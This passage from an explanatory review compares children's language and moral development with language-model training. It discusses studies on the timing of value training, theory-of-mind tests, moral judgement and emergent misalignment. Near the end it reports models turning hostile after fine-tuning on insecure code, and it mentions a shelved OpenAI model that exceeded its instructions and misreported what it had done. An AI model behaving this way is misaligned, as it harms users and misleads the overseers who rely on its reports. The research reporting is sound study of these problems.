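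If conversation partners help mainly by keeping children attentive, children's difficulties with recordings give little reason to expect the same difficulties in a language model, because training adjusts the model on every stretch of text it receives. If partners help mainly by supplying information, the implications for a model depend on whether that information can be learned from text. Neither explanation requires the partner to be a steady caregiver, since the children in the London nurseries learned to talk normally with staff who kept changing.

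This evidence concerns sounds, words and grammar, and moral learning may depend on other people in different ways. A child may learn from a film that snatching a toy makes somebody cry and still snatch toys, because the child on the screen cannot protest to the viewer or take the toy back. None of these experiments measured how children treated other people afterwards.

Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026), in *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers’ Word Learning*, showed 44 children aged three to five animated videos of either a friendly or an unfriendly group of classmates, then taught them four new words. Children who saw the friendly group learned the words better, although the cartoon classmates could not respond to them. The friendly group may have made children more willing to learn, or the unfriendly group may have distracted the children who saw it.

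## Language models given a language or a set of values early or late

Researchers can change when a language model first sees a language and keep nearly everything else the same, whereas a child who first encounters a language at twelve differs from a newborn in much more than timing. Small models that started a second language late learned it at least as well as models that started with both languages, but they forgot most of the first. People who start a second language late tend to learn it less well but keep their first. Experiments on values have had conflicting results. In one, models trained on comments about right and wrong throughout pretraining later did better on moral dilemmas than models trained on the same comments only at the end. In another, models that began safety training partway through pretraining were often the safest. No experiment has found a point after which a language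 model can no longer acquire a language or a set of values.

### Two languages in different orders

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model from scratch, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters and a version of RoBERTa with 125 million. Parameters, or weights, are the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, while RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden tokens.

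Each model learned English and either German or Finnish. For each language, it trained on 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles. In the main experiments, the models went through each language's text six times. The researchers tested only English, so they made it the second language in one experiment and the first in another. They measured how well a model predicted English text, and how often it gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. They also tested comprehension.

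| Order of training | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages together from the start | Slightly worse than when it started late | Kept |
| First language, then only the second | At least as good as when both started together | Mostly forgotten |
| First language, then both | Better than the row above for RoBERTa, worse for GPT-2 | Kept |
| First language, then only the second, with a penalty on changing weights | Much worse | Partly kept |

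The late start did no harm even when the models went through the first language 48 times before switching, and the extra practice did not protect the first language.

The models that learned both languages together had to keep both, while those that learned the second language later could overwrite the first. Most people who learn a second language late keep using their first, so the comparison with people is less direct. The third row of the table is closer to their situation, and it shows no consistent harm from continuing with the first language.

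The models forgot more of their first language than human adults do. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that people who emigrate as adults seldom lose their first language entirely. Children can lose it, however. An earlier study found that adults who had been adopted from Korea to France as children no longer recognised Korean, although some had spent up to eight years in Korea. In this respect, the models still resembled young children, however long they had trained.

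### Making a model harder to change

Constantinescu and colleagues were able to produce both human effects by changing what the model minimised once the second language began:

loss = second-language loss + λ × penalty

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the second language. The penalty grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of training on the first language, and it grows fastest for the weights that mattered most to that language. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

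Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) reused the method in a tiny model, without varying the timing, in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*. They write the penalty as Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the first language, and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to that language. Suppose two weights, with importance 50 and 1, each move by 0.1. If the penalty is multiplied by λ = 20, the first weight adds 20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 to the loss and the second adds 0.2. The model will therefore learn the new language mostly by changing the second weight.

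With the penalty, models kept part of their first language and learned the second much less well. Training for longer did not help much, so the penalty seems to limit how well a model can learn the second language. A very large λ preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second, while a small λ had the reverse effect. Constantinescu and colleagues chose values of λ that made the models about equally good at both languages, 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa. Because they set that balance themselves, it is not evidence about people. The more interesting result is that one restriction on change can both make a second language harder to learn and preserve the first.

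Some theorists have argued that any successful learner will lose flexibility simply by learning. A single successful learner that stays flexible would refute this, and Constantinescu and colleagues believe they have found one in language models. They say their results are also consistent with the theory that brain maturation causes the decline in humans, but support it only weakly. People could still lose flexibility through experience even if these models do not.

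Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may also have made the models artificially flexible. The learning rate determines how far each correction moves the weights, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. The researchers followed standard practice by raising it again when the second language began. The models also did not master English grammar. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence about 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people agree with the test's answers 89 per cent of the time.

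Speech models have given a similar result. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on recordings of speech to children and tested whether they could tell speech sounds apart. Models that started the second language later tended to do better in it, and training longer on the first language did not stop them from forgetting it.

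### A late first language

Every model in these experiments had a first language from the beginning, so the models are comparable to immigrants who learn English late, not to deaf adults who had little access to any language in childhood. Constantinescu and colleagues did not study a late first language because they would have had to train the models on something other than language first. A model learns nothing before its training begins, whereas a deaf child without language still spends those years seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

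One of their experiments comes slightly closer. They trained each GPT-2 model on one of eleven languages, including the programming language Java, before training it on English. The model that started with Java judged English grammar better than most of those that started with a human language. This suggests that a model can learn a human language well after starting on something else. But the differences may be random, and Java is a poor stand-in for a childhood without language because it has a strict grammar of its own and often includes English words in names and comments.

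### Traces of a forgotten language

A model that can no longer use a language may still retain something of it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption with speech recognition models, which turn recorded speech into text. They trained some of the models on German and then only on French. After 4,000 training steps in French, these models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9 per cent. It was 25.4 per cent with scrambled input, so the models got almost nothing from the German audio. These models eventually did as well in French as models trained only on French (93.6 against 93.7 per cent).

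When German returned, these models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14 per cent fewer steps than models that had never heard it. They also needed 13 per cent fewer steps than models that had started with English and then switched to French, so at least part of the advantage came from having heard German in particular. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers, which process the raw sound, with those of a French-only model. Similarly, adults adopted from Korea as children relearn Korean speech sounds faster than people who never heard them.

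Plantinga and colleagues conclude that experience alone can leave the kind of lasting trace that scientists often attribute to a biological critical period. They did not lower the learning rate during training, so frozen weights alone do not explain why the traces lasted. But the result concerns the lost language, and the models learned French late without any lasting disadvantage. This agrees with Constantinescu's results and does not support the idea that experience makes a second language harder to learn.

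### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network forgets when it loses what it has already learned, and loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new things. A critical period for a second language would require a loss of plasticity. Constantinescu's models forgot a great deal but showed no loss of plasticity.

They may not have trained for long enough. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. They discarded each copy so that the original never learned any Vietnamese.

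At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. But every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, began only after the seventh, when it had read 280 billion tokens. Constantinescu's models, of roughly similar size, read at most about 29 billion tokens of their first language (48 times 600 million), so their training probably ended well before any such decline.

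Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues restarted the learning rate with each language, so a falling rate cannot explain the decline. They also found the decline in models that trained on an unchanging mixture of languages. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is smaller when the training data change gradually than when they change abruptly.

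This is the closest thing to an ageing language model in these studies, but it does not look much like a critical period, because the decline was gradual and the models went on learning. Larger models also began to decline later, although the delay grew more slowly than their size. Nobody has shown whether the decline matters in the much larger models that the public uses.

### Networks that first saw blurred pictures

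The best-known example of a critical period in a neural network comes from image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to name the objects in small photographs. They blurred the pictures at first, as a cataract would blur a baby's sight, then switched to sharp ones and trained every network for another 160 passes through them. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network finished with up to three times more errors than one trained only on sharp pictures.

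Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for only 40 passes and varied when this period began. The blur did the most harm when it began about 30 passes into training, and little or none when it began much later. This experiment tests for a sensitive period better than any of the studies of institutionalised children could, because the length of the deprivation stayed the same while its timing changed.

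Networks that first saw the pictures upside down, or first learned the wrong names for the objects, recovered quickly and without lasting harm once the researchers corrected this. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that fine detail does not exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. A lack of information can therefore do less harm than misleading information.

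The damage from blurring is also largely reversible. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), Stanisław Pawlak repeated the main experiment and found the same loss, then nearly removed it by resetting the learning rate to its starting value when he switched to sharp pictures. In his standard set-up the rate fell by 3 per cent with every pass, so after 100 passes each correction was less than a twentieth of its original size, and a network first given sharp pictures then could hardly change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also reports that raising the learning rate again can restore many of the conditions of early training.

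Achille and colleagues found a critical period even when the learning rate stayed constant, although it took longer to develop, so a falling rate is not the whole explanation. But a high enough rate seems to let a network unlearn most of what it learned from the blurred pictures, so the early passes are a sensitive period rather than a critical one.

### Comments on right and wrong, throughout pretraining or at the end

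In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acquire values better when they encounter those values from the start. Aydin, who proposed "model raising", is a co-author. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values an assistant should have. Another language model then added short first-person comments to about 10 per cent of the training documents. Each comment averaged 53 tokens and applied the constitution to the document's text up to that point. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless.

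Some models read these comments throughout pretraining. Others read the same documents without comments and saw them only in the final stage. Training corrected both groups' predictions on exactly the same tokens in total. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 questions with answers in the voice of the comments.

Each question in one test offered four courses of action, only one of which followed the constitution. Models trained on the comments throughout did best, especially on the hard questions. Another test used moral dilemmas that the researchers had not used in training. In one, an AI system discovers that somebody has faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and it must either report this or hide it so that patients can still get the drug. The researchers recorded which choice the model gave a higher probability, and how often that was the choice they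 had classed as risky.

Training on the comments throughout, rather than only at the end, had a larger advantage in the bigger experiment. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, made the risky choice about 4 percentage points less often with comments throughout than with comments only at the end. For models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was about 19 points. On the hard questions about the constitution, the advantage rose from about 7 to 14 points. At the larger size, adding comments only at the end made the model's choices in the dilemmas no safer than leaving them out.

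In the dilemmas, the models trained on the comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

Late comments did help in a third test, which measured how often people or programs could trick a model into answering harmful requests. Models given the comments only at the end did as well as the others or slightly better. So the late comments did affect the models, even though they had little effect on their responses to the dilemmas.

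Later training also affected the result. The early comments improved choices in the dilemmas much less when the researchers used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the voice of the comments. Further training the finished models on chemistry lessons made all of them follow the constitution less well, but those with early comments still followed it better than the others.

### What the early advantage could be due to

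Minder and colleagues conclude that values should be part of training from the start. Their experiment is the best evidence for this so far, because it held the amount of commentary constant. But it compared comments spread over all of pretraining with comments concentrated at the end, and spreading them out may help regardless of when they begin.

The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. The final stage was a cooldown, in which developers normally lower the rate, so the late comments may have changed the weights less than the same comments would have earlier. Pawlak's experiment shows that this effect can easily look like a critical period.

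The late models also differed in learning the documents first and the comments afterwards. In a separate test on the smaller models, the researchers kept the comments throughout but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents themselves. The resulting model followed the constitution about as well as one trained without comments. Comments may work best when a model learns them together with the text they refer to.

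There is also only one set of models at each size, and the larger models had both more parameters and more text. The advantage grew from 4 to 19 points across only two experiments, which cannot show whether the extra parameters or the extra text caused the growth, or whether it would continue.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a study by the data company DatologyAI, found a similar advantage for specialist knowledge. Models predicted chemistry texts, music notation and mathematical proofs better if their pretraining data included a little of this material and they trained on it again at the end than if they trained on it only at the end. Models that saw the material early also forgot less of their general knowledge. With small collections of specialist text, however, it was better to introduce the material later, because a model that sees the same few documents too often starts to memorise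 them.

### Starting safety training partway through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of the text, after 60 per cent, or never. The material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, it also included a tag marking harmful text. Until the safety material began, the researchers trained the models only on text from which they had removed harmful content.

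When the models answered in the usual way, those that started the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent generally gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after post-training. The researchers then trained the models on mathematics problems, because even unrelated training of this kind can weaken safe behaviour. The models that started at 20 per cent kept their safe behaviour best. Before post-training, the least safe model was the one trained only on filtered text, without any safety material.

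Starting early usually worked better with another method of generating answers, in which the model drafts several continuations and drops those after which it predicts the harmful-text tag. This method depends on how well the model has learned to use the tag, and starting earlier gave it more training with the tag.

The models that started receiving safety material earlier also received more of it. A model that started at the beginning of training could receive it during all 600 billion tokens, while one that started 60 per cent of the way through had only 240 billion tokens left. Sam and colleagues reply, correctly, that the amount cannot be the whole explanation, because more material did not consistently make the models safer. But this does not isolate the effect of timing. There may be a best amount, beyond which more safety material makes the ordinary answers worse, and the models that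 started later may have been closer to it.

A third study suggests that a late start can be nearly as good as an early one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well when much is at stake to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in similar scenarios. A model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time before post-training. After post-training, the rate was 13.2 per cent for a model given the documents throughout pretraining and 15.2 per cent for one given them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining.

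The late model did nearly as well with about a tenth as many of these documents. Tice and colleagues also added documents about AI systems that behave badly. When they spread these throughout pretraining, the model behaved better after post-training than one trained without them, but when they added such documents only late, the harm could persist through post-training. In this study, the most recent training documents often had the most influence.

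### Why the studies on values disagree

| Study | Times compared | Same amount of added material? | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout, or only at the end | Yes | Throughout for the constitution and dilemmas; the end was enough for resisting attacks |
| Sam and colleagues | From 0, 20 or 60 per cent onwards | No, more with an earlier start | Often 20 or 60 per cent with ordinary answers; usually 0 per cent with tag-based filtering |
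| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, the last 9 per cent, or the last 1 per cent | No, about ten times more when throughout | Throughout, by a small margin after post-training |

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Sam and colleagues tested whether models would produce harmful answers, while Minder found an advantage for early comments when models chose between values. Both studies had similar measures of resistance to harmful requests, and both found that a model does not need to start learning this resistance at the beginning of training.

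"Late" also means different things in these studies. Even the models that started latest in Sam's study had 40 per cent of pretraining left, much more than a short final stage. They had also trained only on filtered text before that point, whereas Minder's late models had trained on harmful text without comments for most of pretraining. A delay may do little harm unless the model trains on harmful text in the meantime. To test this, researchers could delay Minder's comments for two groups of models and filter the earlier text for only one.

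The contrast between Minder and Tice is harder to explain, because both compared material spread throughout training with material at the end. Tice's documents described the behaviour of AI systems in situations much like those in the test, while Minder's comments applied general principles to ordinary web text. A model may learn quickly from descriptions of behaviour but need more varied practice to learn to apply principles. The learning rate may also have mattered, since Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of the last 9 per cent of training. Neither explanation has been tested.

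### Whether "critical period" is the right name

None of the results on language models shows that late experience must fail, so "critical period" is the wrong name for them. The models learned a second language late without difficulty, and Tice's late documents worked well. Late comments had little effect on the choices in Minder's dilemmas, but the researchers tried only one amount, in one final stage, so they cannot say that more would have failed.

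The evidence on values does not establish even a "sensitive period". To test for one, researchers would have to give different models the same comments during a short window at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, and keep the learning rate and the amount of later training the same. Achille and colleagues did something like this with blurred pictures, but none of the three studies on values did. For now, it is safer to say that the order and spacing of training material can affect a model's values.

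Such an experiment could also test whether values last if a model encounters them only at the beginning. Constantinescu's models lost most of their first language when they stopped receiving text in it, and values might fade the same way. Plantinga's results suggest that a model might then relearn them faster than a model that had never encountered them would learn them.

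## What models trained on text know about people and morals, and what they do

A language model has to learn values from examples, whether those appear early or late in training. A few examples can be enough to identify a moral rule, even if nobody states it. Text contains a vast number of examples, and the leading models of 2026 made no errors on a hard test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Smaller models often fail when the wording changes, and models' moral verdicts are also sensitive to wording. Models that give good answers may still behave badly. Brief training on insecure computer code led models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model after tests showed that it could exceed its instructions and misreport what it had done.

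### How a few examples can teach a rule

Parents tell small children "Don't!" far more often than they explain a rule, and they seldom say what a rule doesn't cover. Yet children learn that they must keep their promises without concluding that they must make everyone else keep theirs. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) explained such distinctions with the "size principle", already used to explain how children learn words. If several rules fit all the examples, the narrowest is the most probable, other things being equal, and each further example that fits them all increases its probability relative to the others.

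Suppose a girl can break a household rule about mess in eight ways. In four, she makes the mess herself, and in the other four, she ignores a mess her brother made. A narrow rule, "don't make a mess", covers only the first four, while a broad rule, "don't leave any mess", covers all eight. Her parents object three times, each time to a mess she made.

If all the violations a rule covers are equally likely to come up, each of these examples had a 1 in 4 chance of occurring under the narrow rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the broad one. Each example so favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and three examples favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. In general, n examples favour the narrow rule by (B/N)ⁿ to 1, where B and N are the numbers of violations that the broad and narrow rules cover. A single telling-off over her brother's mess would rule out the narrow rule.

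The learner's expectations matter too. If the girl had started out thinking the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, the three examples would leave the narrow rule ahead by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, used such expectations to explain a result from the 2016 study. After seeing one person break a rule by deliberately causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it, even though one example is weak evidence. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be of this kind because most rules they have learned are, rather than because of an innate bias.

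*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested the size principle on 480 adults, using an imaginary island with two groups of inhabitants. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. If the first group is small, all four examples are unlikely to come from it unless the rule applies only to that group. The odds in the table assume that the examples are independent and random.

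| First group's share of the island | Odds that the rule covers only that group | Adults who applied it to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The adults responded to the evidence in the right direction, but much less strongly than the odds justified. Carelessness may explain part of this, since when the first group was smallest, about one answer in ten denied that the rule applied even to another ribbon wearer from that group. Partington and colleagues also see a possible bias towards rules that include everyone. A second study tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took the group's size into account, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone.

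These adults inferred a rule from observation alone, though they had been talking with other people all their lives. Text gives a model similar evidence whenever somebody calls an act wrong. But the calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations, and people write mostly about what is unusual or shocking. A learner who treated newspaper reports of theft as a fair sample might conclude that the rule against stealing does not cover minor thefts, such as taking a pen, because newspapers rarely report them.

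May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, finds the theory convincing within its scope, but points out that the evidence it relies on is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. Adults also revise the rules they were taught. May thinks many Americans came to accept gay people because they already loved a gay relative or friend and noticed that it was inconsistent to reject other gay people. The size principle therefore explains how a learner could acquire a community's moral knowledge, but not how anyone comes to see that the community is mistaken.

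### Many sets of values explain the same behaviour

Inferring what people value is harder than inferring which rule they are following. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. They found that the same behaviour is usually optimal under many different reward functions. Even a function that assigns zero to everything fits, because every choice is then equally good.

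A cashier who always gives the correct change while a security camera is on may value honesty, or he may want to keep the money but fear losing his job.

| Action | Reward if he values honesty | Reward if he only fears being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Correct change, camera on | 2 | 0 |
| Short change, camera on | 0 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Correct change, camera off | 2 | 0 |
| Short change, camera off | 0 | 1 |

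Both cashiers give the correct change while the camera is on, so another thousand days of recordings would not help tell them apart. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. This method selects one reward function but does not guarantee that it is the true one.

Watching the cashier with the camera off would help much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that, for agents whose choices are partly random, the ambiguity can be resolved if the reward stays the same and the observations come from sufficiently different environments or from agents who give different weight to the future.

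Text covers many environments, and people also write about their motives, as de Font-Reaulx's argument about choices nobody will ever face suggests. A model can learn from a novel that one honest cashier is afraid and another is proud. But people also lie about their motives, and developers face the same ambiguity when they try to judge the model itself. Its good answers in tests may fit several dispositions, just as a cashier's honesty may come from fear or pride.

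### Reasoning about beliefs before and after post-training

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds, and another in which it matched human performance. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that such success could be fragile. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 did not account for the character being able to see the popcorn. Both models are several generations old and had been through post-training.

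In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models with publicly available weights, many of which had only been pretrained. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

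Fourteen of the 41 models gave the old place relatively more probability when the character had not seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, the average model 56.4 per cent and people 82.7 per cent. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher, while post-training made no reliable difference. A version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters was among the best even before post-training, so learning by observation alone can make a model somewhat sensitive to what a character knows. The sample did not include the leading commercial models, which are probably much better at the task.

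These averages hide a weakness. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed OLMo 2 through training and compared different endings of the same stories. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
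| David missed the move | Better than chance after pretraining | Worse than chance after pretraining, much improved by post-training |
| David saw the move | Accuracy dropped late in pretraining | Did well |

A model that predicted the old place whenever the text contained "thinks" would pass when David's belief was false and fail when it was true. OLMo 2 partly behaved this way. Trott and colleagues found that human readers also chose the old place more often after "thinks", probably because "David thinks it's in the garage" often hints that it isn't there. The bias therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to understand belief, but it can raise the score of a model that has no such understanding.

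Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, who had moved the wine herself and so knew where it was. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model still favoured the garage, especially if David had missed the move. It could usually identify who had moved the wine, but not who had originally put it in the garage. Someone who solved the original problem by keeping track of who had seen what should find these questions easy.

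The amount of text mattered too. The older Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, performed at chance whatever their size. OLMo 2 began to pass only after training on far more text than any person could read. Rivière and colleagues conclude that models can learn sensitivity to beliefs from text, but that text was not enough to make this ability robust in the models they tested.

A harder test, also used in the Polish study of deaf children, is to say what one character thinks another believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports preliminary results from stories about the colour of an object. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, was right 9 per cent of the time after pretraining and 94 per cent after post-training. Frontier models made no errors. Pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters failed when they only had to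 complete the text, giving the object's true colour instead.

The pretrained versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach perfect scores when the researchers gave them an explicit framework for the answer. Pretraining had apparently taught them much of what they needed, and post-training made them use it without help. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they look that models learn about beliefs mainly in post-training. But the framework may have supplied some of the reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of the ability came from text alone.

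Models may also solve these problems with general mechanisms rather than an ability specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced the computation in a post-trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One set of components detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and another retrieves the answer. The researchers compared stories about beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs and with tasks that used no natural language, and found that general mechanisms contributed much of the performance. They do not rule out that the model also has some mechanisms specific to beliefs. By contrast, all the homesigners in Nicaragua could answer the question about the photograph, but none could answer the questions about belief.

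### Moral judgement and its sensitivity to wording

Pretrained models also contain information about moral categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven of them for the five categories of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). In every model, internal activity differed measurably between categories. Post-training changed these differences in some places but did not create them.

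The finding is evidence that models can learn moral distinctions just by predicting text, though the threshold was low. One criterion required only that a measure of separation exceed 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detecting that a sentence is about loyalty is also much easier than judging whether a particular betrayal was justified.

A model's moral judgement of a situation can depend on details that should not matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reworded stories in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and recorded how often four models' verdicts changed.

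| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Retelling it in the third person | 27.3% |
| Replacing the forum abbreviation "AITA" with "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| Making the narrator more self-critical | 10.5% |

Switching to the third person changed more verdicts than the narrator's self-criticism did, even though the switch adds no evidence and self-criticism could reasonably count as evidence of guilt. A changed verdict doesn't always show shallow understanding, because many of these disputes are close and a small change to the account can change the verdict. The abbreviation comes from an online forum where strangers judge one another, so it may prompt a model to predict the forum's verdict instead of giving an ordinary moral judgement.

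More consistent moral answers are not necessarily better. A model that always sides with whoever is telling the story is perfectly consistent, but its answers are worth very little. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral arguments, using rewards that came from the models themselves, and tested whether their judgement improved. One test measured consistency by reversing the order of the options. Others checked whether a model sided with the narrator of an advice post regardless of the facts, and whether it could find the moral of a fable after someone had rewritten the story. The training made models more decisive but also "pliable".

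Post-training does seem to make models' moral answers more consistent when they play the same character repeatedly. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire while playing different characters. Consistency within a character depended strongly on which company made the model, not on the model's size, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most consistent. How far answers shifted from one character to another was similar across companies. The study attributes consistency within a character mainly to post-training, and the shift between characters mainly to pretraining. This inference is indirect, because companies also use different pretraining data.

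### Why predicting text does not settle conduct

Pretraining naturally gives a model the ability to answer as many different characters. The text includes letters from honest doctors and from swindlers, and the model is trained to predict both. It can predict a swindler's letter better if it represents what the victim believes and which lies will sound plausible, and the same information could help someone warn the victim.

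Suppose that 90 per cent of letters with a certain opening are honest and 10 per cent are swindles. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. A model that gives the honest continuation a probability of 0.99 has a higher average loss, about 0.47. Training will therefore push the second model towards predicting swindles as often as they occur, however well it can tell that swindling is wrong.

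The pretraining objective rewards predicting what people write, but does not specify which of those people the model should behave like when it answers a question or carries out a task. A pretrained model may behave well or badly depending on how the text it is given begins. Developers use post-training to make the model reliably behave as one character, the helpful assistant, but experiments have shown that further training can easily undo this.

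### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a post-trained model and gave it further training on a narrow task, known as fine-tuning, using examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 per cent on 48 they had fixed in advance. The 6 per cent figure is the better guide to how widespread the effect was.

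Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws in the code therefore cannot have caused the misalignment by themselves. The course setting changed the apparent intention of the person supplying the code, who now had a good reason to include flaws and was no longer passing the code off as safe.

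This suggests that fine-tuning changes which kind of character the model portrays. Alternatively, the changes that help the model write insecure code may also happen to affect its other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both ideas on one post-trained Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, the researchers located a pattern of internal activity associated with a bad character. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned.

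Blocking the same pattern in the updates to the model's weights left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent. If the bad behaviour were only a side effect of where those updates fell, blocking them there should have reduced it. The experiment therefore favours the first explanation, at least for this model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

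*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's behavior can get worse while it retains the relevant knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. They then "steered" it by adding a pattern of activity that they had linked to honesty in the original model. The table shows the better result of the two steering methods for each measure.

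| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 20.8% |
| Score on a test of honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% |

After fine-tuning, the model behaved worse, but its internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers was still usable. Steering made it more honest than the original model but removed only about half of the misaligned answers, so honesty was only part of what had changed. A usable pattern of activity is not the same as full moral knowledge. A further test would be to ask the fine-tuned model to judge its own bad advice when somebody else gives it. If it condemned the advice, that would clearly show a gap between what it knows and what it does.

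The percentages are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. A single rate can also mix bad values with a general loss of ability, since a model that has become worse at everything will give some harmful answers by mistake. Researchers have nevertheless found the effect in many model families and with several fine-tuning methods. They still disagree about why it spreads so widely.

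### A model that OpenAI did not release

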